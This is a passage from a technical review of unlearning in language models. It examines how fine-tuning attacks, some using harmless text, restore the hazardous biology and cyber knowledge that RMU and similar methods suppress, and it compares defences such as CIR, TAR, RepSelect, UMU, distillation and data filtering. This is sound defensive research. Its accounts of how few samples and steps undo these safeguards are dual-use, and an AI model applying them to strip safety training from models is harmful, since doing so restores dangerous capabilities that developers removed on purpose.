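Sondej and Yang give a similar explanation for unlearning in general. They think most methods damage general representations that hazardous and harmless text share, and that fine-tuning on almost anything repairs them. They ran unlearning 50 times and noted the lowest WMDP accuracy each model had reached before its loss on the retain set rose by 0.1%. A fine-tuning attack then restored accuracy to at most that level, so it reversed only the forgetting that came with damage. They found the 0.1% limit by trial and error, so it may not fit other runs as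 well, but RMU far exceeded it in later experiments with the same type of model.

Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) concluded in *Rethinking Benign Relearning* that sentence form matters more than topic in how well harmless text restores forgotten knowledge. They taught a model facts about invented authors, then made it forget ten of those authors. Fine-tuning on questions about other authors' full names brought the forgotten names back, while fine-tuning on other facts about the forgotten authors did much less. The questions with the same form as the forgotten ones also produced gradients closer to theirs.

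They also reexamined an earlier benchmark in which the topic of the fine-tuning text had appeared decisive. The benchmark's sets of related text were larger, so the model trained on them for more steps. When the number of steps was equal, related text lost most of its advantage. In one test on Harry Potter, even "Lorem ipsum" filler worked about as well as text about the characters.

Sentence form is unlikely to explain much of RMU's recovery. Yoon and colleagues tested methods that lower the probability of particular answers, which can mainly suppress the repeated phrasing around a name. RMU trains on activations from scientific papers, and web pages don't share such phrasing with the benchmark's questions. Shared gradients could still play a role in RMU's recovery. Yoon and colleagues also found that adapters restored forgotten answers faster than full fine-tuning did, as one would expect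 if the repair is simple, and this could be true of RMU as well.

### The directions that return first

In *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) use the way a model's activations vary to try to explain why the scrambling is easy to reverse. Principal component analysis finds the direction in which the activations vary most, then the perpendicular direction with the most remaining variance, and so on. These directions are the principal components v₁, v₂, …, and σₖ² is the variance along vₖ. In language models, a few dominant components account for most of the variance, and thousands of minor ones account for the rest.

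Write h_o for an activation in the original model, h_u after unlearning and h_r after relearning. The change ratio is the share of the movement that unlearning causes along one component:

change ratioₖ = |(h_u − h_o)·vₖ| / Σⱼ |(h_u − h_o)·vⱼ|

The recovery ratio is the part of that movement that relearning reverses:

recovery ratioₖ = (h_u − h_r)·vₖ / (h_u − h_o)·vₖ

If unlearning moves a component from 2 to 10 and relearning moves it back to 3, the recovery ratio is 7/8, or 88%.

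Xiao and colleagues found that unlearning in Llama-3.1-8B mainly changed the dominant components. Relearning often reversed more than 90% of that change, but much less of the change along minor components. The pattern held for RMU, gradient ascent and NPO, and for unlearning with both adapters and full fine-tuning.

They derive an approximation for how recovery proceeds:

recovery ratioₖ ≈ 1 − exp(−c·σₖ²·steps)

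Here c is a positive constant that sets the speed of relearning and is unrelated to the length c of RMU's target. If c·σₖ² is 0.5 per step for a dominant component and 0.005 for a minor one, ten steps restore 1 − e⁻⁵ ≈ 99% of the dominant component and 1 − e⁻⁰·⁰⁵ ≈ 5% of the minor one.

A higher learning rate would help the attacker only a little. The overshooting described earlier limits the increase to a factor of four, and ten steps at that rate would restore at most 18% of the minor component. More steps would work, however, since 1,000 steps at the original rate restore 99% of it. Xiao and colleagues argue that minor components would be hard to restore even with more steps, because they encode details particular to each text, and gradients from different texts cancel out.

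### How well the theory fits RMU

The derivation assumes that the weights change little enough for activations to respond linearly. It also assumes that the attacker's texts vary along the same dominant directions as the forget set. The second assumption is reasonable for other texts on the same subject and may hold for the most general directions in any text.

A third assumption in the derivation, that RMU's target is small noise compared with the variance along the first component, fits RMU poorly. In Zephyr-7B, RMU worked only at layers where activations started out shorter than the target. The variance along one component cannot exceed the average squared length of an activation, so at those layers the target's squared length is larger than that variance.

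A random vector also overlaps little with the dominant components. If its direction were spread evenly over 4,096 dimensions, the first 32 components would contain only about 0.8% of its squared length. But RMU's targets all lean toward the diagonal, which may or may not overlap with those components. If it doesn't, most of the added vector lies along minor components, where the theory predicts slow recovery.

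Xiao and colleagues nevertheless found that RMU mainly changed dominant components, possibly because they averaged over all 32 layers. Standard RMU leaves the weights of most layers unchanged, so the activations in those layers change only because their inputs do. Removing the disturbance early in the model would restore all these activations at once. Any method that replaces varied activations with one fixed point will also appear to change the dominant components most, because these varied the most to begin with.

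### Two ways to avoid the dominant components

Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR), the method that Sondej and Yang propose, filters each weight update. Ordinary training multiplies g by aᵀ, as above. CIR first removes from a the mean direction and the first 24 principal components, and from g the mean direction and the first 36:

a_pure = a − Σₖ (a·vₖ)vₖ

It then updates the weights with g_pure·a_pureᵀ and recomputes the components after every pass over the data. Because a_pure is relatively specific to the hazardous facts, unlearning does less damage to other text, and other text contains little that could reverse the change.

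Sondej and Yang tested the effect of the CIR filter using a loss that pushes activations away from their original direction. WMDP cybersecurity accuracy after relearning was 57.2% without CIR and 43.7% with it. Changing the loss to one that directly targets the output of the MLP blocks lowered accuracy further, to 37.4%. They report that their full method reduces accuracy after relearning 30 to 80 times as much as the best alternative, but these ratios are so large mainly because the alternative barely reduced it. They did not include RMU in the comparison.

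Minor-component unlearning (MCU), from Xiao and colleagues, changes the loss instead of the update. Applied to RMU, it replaces the forget loss with

‖P(h) − c·u‖²

where c is again RMU's length and P removes the mean direction and the largest principal components, 32 directions in all for cybersecurity and eight for biology. The loss no longer trains the model to erase those components.

Xiao and colleagues combined both methods with RMU on Llama-3.1-8B and used the held-out relearning test. They measured accuracy as the average probability the model gives to the correct letter, so guessing still scores 25%. The table shows results for WMDP cybersecurity, where the original model scored 57.6%. The recovered shares are calculated from the accuracies.

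| Method | After unlearning | After relearning | Recovered share | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 28.7% | 54.6% | 90% | 52.8% |
| RMU + MCU | 28.8% | 53.9% | 87% | 49.3% |
| RMU + CIR | 28.0% | 50.5% | 76% | 64.1% |
| RMU + CIR + MCU | 31.7% | 43.3% | 45% | 64.7% |

MCU alone made little difference in two tests, which suggests that RMU is not easy to reverse mainly because its loss moves dominant components. MCU lowered accuracy after relearning by 0.7 points in one test, which is negligible with about 40 questions, and changed it by 1.1 points on biology. On the dates of historical events, accuracy after relearning was 54.9% with MCU and 64.3% without it, but MMLU accuracy was also almost five points lower with MCU.

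MCU may have done less than CIR by itself because removing 32 of 4,096 directions barely changes a random target vector. The model may still learn to add nearly the same vector, and a rank-one edit would still block it. Xiao and colleagues also acknowledge that confining the loss to minor components does not confine the weight changes to them. CIR acts on the weight changes directly, which may be why it was more effective alone and why MCU helped once CIR was in place. Adding MCU to CIR lowered accuracy after relearning by a further 7 points on cybersecurity and 8 on biology.

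The theory has better support outside RMU. Xiao and colleagues used CIR with a loss on MLP outputs and compared removing the 32 largest directions with removing 32 random ones. Cybersecurity accuracy after relearning was 31.6% when they removed the largest directions. Removing random ones gave 37.6%, about the same as removing none. So the choice of directions matters, at least for that loss.

Other factors also matter. Sharpness-aware minimization favors solutions that small weight changes do not disturb. On biology, adding it to RMU and CIR gave 33.0% after relearning, compared with 39.5% for MCU, but MMLU accuracy was six points lower.

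The plain RMU models are also a poor baseline. Their MMLU accuracy fell from 65.1% to 52.8% after unlearning cybersecurity and to 45.5% after unlearning biology, whereas Li and colleagues' models lost only one or two points. CIR prevented nearly all of this damage, so some of its apparent benefit may be due to the baseline being badly trained. The damage can also make RMU look more durable than it is. Plain RMU recovered only 62% of its lost accuracy on biology, far less than in most other studies, probably because a model that has lost about 20 points on MMLU answers biology questions badly even when it has regained the facts.

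## Variants and alternatives meant to last longer

CIR and MCU, the two methods that avoid the dominant components, slow the recovery of an RMU model but do not stop it. Other methods change how the model trains, which parts of its weights move, or what the developer does before and after unlearning. A method delays recovery if the attacker still gets the knowledge back but needs more examples, more steps or a better learning rate. It prevents recovery if none of the knowledge remains and the attacker has to teach the model the subject from scratch. The methods' designers ran most of the tests below, using short attacks that can show a delay but are not enough to show that a method prevents recovery.

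### Flattening the loss around the unlearned weights

Fan, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Towards LLM Unlearning Resilient to Relearning Attacks*, applied sharpness-aware minimization to unlearning. Ordinary unlearning makes the forget loss low at the final weights θ. Their version tries to keep it low throughout a small neighborhood of θ:

min over θ of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ρ of L_forget(θ + δ) ] + α·L_retain(θ)

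Here δ is a change an attacker might make to the weights, and ρ limits its length. In practice, each training step moves the weights a distance ρ toward relearning, computes the gradient of the forget loss there, and applies that gradient to the weights it started from.

Two groups compared their own methods with sharpness-aware minimization, applied to NPO instead of RMU, and both found that plain NPO resisted relearning better. In *RepSelect*, Sondej, Yang and Mahdi (2026) fine-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B on hazardous biology facts, then measured the probability they gave to the correct answers about other facts. It averaged 16.8% per token for the original model, 14.8% for NPO and 15.6% for NPO with sharpness-aware minimization. In *Not All Change Is Damage*, Li, Tao and colleagues (2026), a different team from RMU's designers, got the same result in all four combinations of model and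 benchmark they tried.

Neither result is decisive, since Sondej and colleagues reused settings they had tuned for plain NPO. Xiao and colleagues combined sharpness-aware minimization with CIR on RMU itself and got lower accuracy after relearning, but MMLU scores also fell somewhat.

The size of the neighborhood may explain the weak results. Sondej and colleagues set ρ to 0.01, the default, and also tried 0.1. AdamW, a common optimizer for fine-tuning, can move each weight by about the learning rate in its first step. At a learning rate of 10⁻⁵, moving eight billion weights by that much covers a distance of

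10⁻⁵ × √(8 × 10⁹) ≈ 0.9

A single step of full fine-tuning can therefore move the model's weights about 90 times as far as the default ρ of 0.01. Much of that movement may not help the attacker, but a flat loss within that radius is little evidence of what happens after a hundred such steps.

### Making unlearning invariant to later tasks

Invariant LLM unlearning (ILU), from Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), anticipates fine-tuning on harmless tasks. In simplified form, it adds a penalty on the gradient of such a task:

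L_unlearn(θ) + λ‖∇L_task(θ)‖²

If the gradient is small at the unlearned weights, fine-tuning on that task should change them little, so it is unlikely to undo the unlearning by accident. The hope is that this protection extends to tasks the developer did not include.

In the GSM8K experiment described earlier, fine-tuning recovered 61% of what unlearning had removed from the model trained with RMU and ILU, compared with 92% for plain RMU. The ILU model also ended almost 12 points lower on WMDP biology, although unlearning had removed less from it.

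ILU substantially delayed the return of the removed knowledge during fine-tuning on one harmless dataset, but the same fine-tuning eventually brought most of it back, so the knowledge was still in the model. An attacker who trains on biology papers would also be using a different gradient from the one the penalty keeps small.

### Rehearsing the attack

Tamper Attack Resistance (TAR) follows its Random Mapping stage with a stage that simulates attacks. It fine-tunes a copy of the model, measures how well the safeguard survives in the copy, and adjusts the original weights to make it survive better. The objective has the form

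min over θ of E over attacks [ L_safe(attack(θ)) ] + λ·L_capability(θ)

where attack(θ) stands for the weights after simulated fine-tuning.

TAR was designed to provide safeguards that hold for hundreds of fine-tuning steps. It can be compared with RMU in a separate test by Rosati and colleagues, which used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and several learning rates. The table shows how many more steps each defended model needed than the original model to pass 60% on WMDP biology.

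| Learning rate | Extra steps with RMU | Extra steps with TAR |
|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 10 | 96 |
| 10⁻⁵ | 10 | 46 |
| 3 × 10⁻⁵ | 13 | 56 |

TAR delayed the attacker four to ten times as long as RMU did, but the attack still took at most about 126 steps at these rates, which is very little work for anyone who can fine-tune the model.

In *A Robust Unlearning Method with Adaptive Knowledge Guidance and Memory Preservation*, Tian and Zhou introduce ALMPU, a variant of RMU that uses a milder kind of rehearsal. ALMPU first finds the attention heads (the parallel units that make up an attention block) that matter most for hazardous text. It then alternates between an ordinary RMU update and a search for small changes to those heads' outputs that would restore the original model's predictions. The unlearning is supposed to hold despite these changes, but Tian and Zhou write that the RMU update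 does not involve them, so it is unclear how the weights become robust to them.

Their main test fine-tuned Zephyr-7B on samples from the biology forget set. The table shows their scores converted to WMDP biology accuracy. The original model scored 64.6%.

| Samples | RMU | Recovered share | ALMPU | Recovered share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29.1% | | 29.9% | |
| 5 | 40.8% | 33% | 29.1% | −2% |
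| 10 | 48.4% | 54% | 33.3% | 10% |
| 15 | 62.4% | 94% | 38.6% | 25% |
| 20 | 61.8% | 92% | 45.4% | 45% |
| 50 | 63.9% | 98% | 57.8% | 80% |

With 50 samples, ALMPU was still below the accuracy that RMU reached with 15, so the attacker needed more than three times as much text to reach that level. Accuracy was still rising at 50 samples, so ALMPU clearly only delayed the recovery. Choosing the heads carefully seems to contribute little to this delay, because changing every head in the layer gave slightly lower accuracy after 50 samples (56.9%), although unlearning was weaker before fine-tuning.

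ALMPU had no advantage when the attacker used Wikitext. After 500 samples, both models were still at about 32%. McKinney and colleagues achieved full recovery with Wikitext, but they used a larger attack, with 1,600 passages and updates to all the weights. A model may therefore survive a few hundred encyclopedia passages only because the attack was too weak.

### Penalizing the single direction

If RMU is fragile because it relies on one added vector, a developer could try to penalize that vector during training. duahaulaplanh proposes a contest between an attacker and a defender. The attacker looks for the unit vector r that, when added to the model's activations, brings its predictions closest to a uniform distribution over all tokens. The defender then adds a term to RMU's forget loss:

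L′_forget = L_forget + λ · mean over tokens of (h·r)²

where h is the activation on hazardous text. The new term pushes activations to have no component along r, so that the model has to find a more complicated way to fail. The proposal is untested, since all the experiments in the post, on Gemma-2-2B, concern plain RMU.

A short calculation suggests a difficulty. Suppose the attacker finds RMU's own direction u, and write a for the activation's component along it. The two losses then ask for

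min over a of (a − c)² + λa²

which gives a = c/(1 + λ). With λ = 1, the model would add a vector half as long in the same direction, and an attacker could remove it just as before. If the attacker finds some other direction, the penalty hardly affects u at all. A penalty like this probably works against RMU's target without replacing it, so a developer who wants more complicated unlearning may need a different forget loss.

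duahaulaplanh raises two further doubts. The mechanism may occupy several directions, in which case penalizing one would leave the others. And a vector that makes predictions uniform need not be the one whose removal brings back the most knowledge.

### RepSelect and the directions an attacker uses

RepSelect does not use a random target. It lowers the probability of hazardous text, as gradient ascent does, but changes the weights mainly in directions that other text rarely uses. CIR, which two of the same researchers designed, is based on the same idea, but RepSelect adds up the gradient over the whole forget set, filters it once, and makes a single change to the weights.

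The filter starts from a singular value decomposition, which writes the gradient of a weight matrix as a sum of input and output directions. Each pair has a singular value sᵢ that measures its strength. For the 512 strongest pairs, RepSelect multiplies the component along each input direction by s_min/sᵢ, where s_min is the smallest of the 512 values, and does the same on the output side. The strength of a pair becomes

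sᵢ × (s_min/sᵢ)² = s_min²/sᵢ

If s_min is 1, a pair with strength 10 ends up with strength 0.1. As a result, the directions that would have dominated the update contribute the least of the 512.

Before computing the gradient, RepSelect also trains a temporary adapter on the hazardous text. This activates knowledge the model normally suppresses, so the update can target it. The adapter made little difference on WMDP, whose questions the model answers readily anyway, but it helped with unlearning tendencies such as flattery.

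Sondej and colleagues compared RepSelect with RMU and four other methods. They let each method change the model until its predictions on Wikitext reached a KL divergence (a measure of how much two probability distributions differ) of 0.01 from the original model's. They then fine-tuned each model for ten passes over one half of the hazardous facts and tested it on the other half, choosing a learning rate at which recovery levelled off. The table shows the average probability per token of the correct answers on WMDP biology.

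| Model | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 16.0% | 6.7% |
| RMU before any attack | 15.9% | 6.7% |
| RepSelect before any attack | 1.7% | 2.3% |
| RepSelect after fine-tuning | 3.3% | 3.4% |

After unlearning with RepSelect, fine-tuning restored 11% of the lost probability on Llama and 25% on Qwen, far less than RMU models usually regain. In free-form answers after the same attack on Llama, the original model reproduced 28.3% of the words in the reference answer, the RMU model 27.9% and the RepSelect model 16.9%.

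RMU scored low in this comparison because it failed to unlearn much within the limit on side effects. It had removed almost nothing before the attack began, so its score does not measure how quickly its unlearning reverses. The limit was strict compared with the KL divergence of 0.053 that McKinney and colleagues measured for the released RMU version of Zephyr-7B, although they used ordinary instructions instead of Wikitext. Sondej and colleagues also used biology web pages as the retain set, and RMU works poorly when the retain and forget sets overlap.

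They did repeat the experiment on Llama with looser limits, up to 0.3. Every rival method, including RMU, still gave the correct answers a probability above 11% after the attack, compared with 0.5% for RepSelect. RepSelect had lost over 20 points on MMLU at that point, but only one to three at a limit of 0.03. Each method kept its settings from the search at 0.01, so RMU might have done better with a new search.

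RepSelect also withstood weaker attacks. Fine-tuning on biology web pages or Wikitext raised the probability by at most 0.1 points, as did rounding the weights to fewer bits, which can undo some other kinds of unlearning. An attacker who knew about the filter and trained only in the directions RepSelect had used recovered less than ordinary fine-tuning did. This is a weak form of adaptation, though, because it limits the attacker to directions where learning is slow.

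The theoretical case for RepSelect depends on where an attacker's updates go. In one layer of Llama, 34% of the part of the attacker's update that Sondej and colleagues analyzed fell along the 50 strongest directions for hazardous text, compared with about 6% of RepSelect's. They prove that if RepSelect avoided the k strongest directions completely, and the attacker's update were proportional to the forget gradient, the share of the attack that could interfere with the unlearning would be

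εₖ = Σ over i > k of sᵢ² / Σ over all i of sᵢ²

This is small if a few directions dominate the gradient. But an attacker does not have to cancel RepSelect's change to restore an answer. Write W for the original weights, a for an activation, ΔW_u for the unlearning and ΔW_a for the attack. The layer then outputs

(W + ΔW_u + ΔW_a)a

and since a usually has a large component along the strong directions, ΔW_a can correct the output while leaving ΔW_u untouched. The proof therefore shows that the edit survives, which does not guarantee that the model stays ignorant.

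This method still has the strongest measured resistance to fine-tuning of those covered here that edit an already trained model. However, only its designers have tested it, using a fine-tuning attack on a few hundred short sentences. A longer attack by another group would show whether the knowledge that did not return is gone or only slow to return.

### Update-matched unlearning

A model that has become bad at learning anything will also be slow to relearn hazardous biology. TAR's objective does not rule this out, since it measures the model's abilities only before the simulated attack. Li, Tao and colleagues designed update-matched unlearning (UMU) to block relearning without blocking learning in general.

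UMU starts from a model that RMU or another method has already unlearned, with weights θ₀. In each round, it briefly fine-tunes a copy of the current model on the forgotten answers and records how the weights have changed after 5, 10 and 20 steps. It applies each recorded change Δₖ to both the model it is training, θ_φ, and a frozen copy of θ₀. The loss is the average over the three changes of

L_forget(θ_φ + Δₖ) + λ · KL(θ₀ + Δₖ ‖ θ_φ + Δₖ)

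When RMU is the starting method, the forget loss is RMU's own, so activations on hazardous text have to stay near the target even after an attack. The second term compares the two models' predictions on retained text.

The frozen copy is updated as well so that the loss doesn't train the model to resist learning. Suppose the recorded fine-tuning raises the probability of some harmless next word from 20% to 50%. Without the update, matching the frozen copy would pull the trained model back toward 20%. With the update, both models have moved to 50%, so there is no difference for the loss to correct.

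Li, Tao and colleagues tested RMU with and without UMU on two benchmarks. TOFU contains facts about invented authors that the model has just learned through fine-tuning, and FaithUn contains facts about real people from the model's original training. In the harmful attack, they fine-tuned on 10% or 30% of the forgotten facts and tested the model on the rest. In the benign attack, they fine-tuned on 1,000 ordinary instructions. They tried several learning rates and training lengths and reported the highest recovery. Each cell shows the number for RMU first, then for RMU with UMU.

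| Benchmark and model | Harmful, 10% | Harmful, 30% | Benign | New task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TOFU, Llama-3.2-3B | 88.0 / 52.3 | 91.0 / 58.2 | 20.3 / 15.4 | 79.7 / 84.0 |
| TOFU, Qwen3-4B | 89.1 / 53.0 | 92.1 / 58.9 | 20.9 / 15.9 | 82.0 / 85.6 |
| FaithUn, Llama-3.2-3B | 52.6 / 15.8 | 75.5 / 24.6 | 14.3 / 5.3 | 78.1 / 83.2 |
| FaithUn, Qwen3-4B | 41.8 / 12.3 | 46.3 / 14.0 | 23.6 / 10.5 | 81.6 / 85.2 |

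The first three columns measure how much of the forgotten material the model reproduces on TOFU and its multiple-choice accuracy on FaithUn. The last column measures how accurately the model sorts news articles after fine-tuning for that task. UMU used the same task to choose among its saved models, but the RMU models with UMU also learned three other tasks better in all four rows.

UMU had a large effect against the harmful attacks. On FaithUn with Llama, the stronger attack restored 82% of the original accuracy without UMU and 27% with it. The benign results are much less informative. On TOFU, answers to randomly chosen wrong questions already score 19.7, so the benign attack had recovered almost nothing from plain RMU, and there was little for UMU to prevent.

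On TOFU, UMU delayed recovery rather than preventing it, since more than half of the reference wording returned. The FaithUn results look closer to prevention, but both methods had reduced accuracy there to exactly zero. Guessing would get some answers right, so the models had either stopped choosing any option or learned to avoid the correct one, and avoiding it requires information about which option is correct.

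Tests with gradient difference as the starting method show what each of UMU's two parts contributes. On TOFU with Llama, the 10% attack gave a score of 45.4 without defense, 23.9 with rehearsal and a frozen copy that did not receive the update, and 25.0 with full UMU. Accuracy on the news task was 82.0%, 78.9% and 85.2%, in the same order. Rehearsing the attack therefore provides the resistance, while updating the frozen copy preserves the ability to learn. Raising the weight λ from 1 to 3 lowered the attack score from 25.0 to 11.3, which is surprising because the term λ multiplies does not directly penalize recovery.

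Li, Tao and colleagues report the same pattern for RMU on WMDP with Llama-3.2-3B, with slightly lower scores on retained knowledge and general ability. They give these results only in a chart, so the recovered share is not available. UMU also used more compute than sharpness-aware minimization, at 0.55 GPU-hours compared with 0.15 for a three-billion-weight model and 40 forgotten questions. A developer has to repeat the rehearsal for every unlearned model.

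### Reapplying the update after fine-tuning

RMU's designers suggested that a company with private weights run the whole procedure again after a customer fine-tunes its model. McKinney and colleagues tested a cheaper approach, which stores the change that unlearning made to the weights and adds it to the fine-tuned model:

θ_new = θ_fine-tuned + (θ_unlearned − θ_base)

Adding the RMU update again after fine-tuning takes one addition per weight and no training. It could work because the update makes the MLP blocks output the added vector, so adding it again should restore at least some of that output. However, the update was fitted to the original model's activations. If fine-tuning has changed them, the blocks may detect hazardous text less reliably.

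McKinney and colleagues attacked Zephyr-7B models with fine-tuning, then reapplied the stored unlearning update. This lowered WMDP biology accuracy again, even in models they had trained directly on hazardous papers. Reapplying the update worked considerably better with K-FADE than with RMU or ELM. K-FADE's update may combine better with later training because it affects other text less, but the experiment does not isolate the cause.

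Reapplication repairs the model after an attack but leaves the old knowledge in the weights. The company also has to check that adding the repair preserves the improvement the customer wanted. Reapplication offers no protection once anyone else has the weights, because an attacker can leave out the repair.

### Distilling into a fresh model

Every method described so far edits weights that once encoded the hazardous knowledge. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote and colleagues, 2025) instead proposed unlearning a model first and then distilling it, which means training a second model, the student, to imitate its outputs. The student starts with random weights.

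The student never receives the old weights, so it can only learn what the unlearned model's outputs reveal. In the notation used earlier, let S be the student's weights, O the outputs it trains on, and Y the answer to a hazardous question. If the training texts themselves contain nothing about Y, then

I(S; Y) ≤ I(O; Y)

A student model trained on the unlearned model's outputs cannot learn knowledge that doesn't affect those outputs. Distillation would therefore make RMU's main weakness, that the facts remain in the weights, less of a problem, since scrambled outputs may be enough to keep those facts from the student.

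RMU may still be a poor starting point for distillation. It leaves predictions nearly unchanged on text that doesn't trigger the added vector, and if some of that text touches on the forgotten subject, the student can learn about the subject from those predictions. Distilling an RMU model would then be like training on text that RMU had filtered imperfectly. In an arithmetic experiment by Lee and colleagues, models distilled after RMU resisted relearning less well than models distilled after other unlearning methods.

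The main drawback is the compute required, which Sondej and colleagues put on the order of pretraining. Lee and colleagues also tried a version that needs less compute. It adds noise to a copy of the unlearned model's weights, then distills the unlearned model into that damaged copy. More noise destroys more of the old knowledge but requires more training to repair the rest. On synthetic language and arithmetic tasks, the strongest setting resisted relearning as well as a model retrained from scratch on perfectly filtered data, using 60% to 80% of the compute. With less noise, some of the old weights survive, which weakens the argument for prevention.

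### Filtering hazardous text before pretraining

Filtering removes hazardous documents from the training data, so there is no earlier learning from them to undo. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on filtered data. In their own tests, these models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of text about biological threats, more than ten times as well as methods applied after training.

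Rosati and colleagues' test, described earlier, was less favorable to filtering at the highest learning rate, where the filtered model resisted fine-tuning only a little more than five times as long as the RMU model. Rosati and colleagues attacked with different data than O'Brien and colleagues, so the step counts are not directly comparable. But both groups found that filtering lasted much longer than unlearning after training.

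Filtering training data prevents the recovery of the facts it removes, because the model never learned them, but it only delays someone willing to teach the model those facts. The model can still learn from documents the filter misses, and it can use hazardous information in the prompt, for instance from a web search.

A developer about to pretrain a model can filter the data as part of that work. If the model is already finished, filtering requires pretraining it again, as does every later decision to remove another subject. The developer also has to choose what to filter before anyone knows exactly which knowledge will prove dangerous, whereas RMU can be applied once the developer has identified the problem, starting from a small collection of papers.
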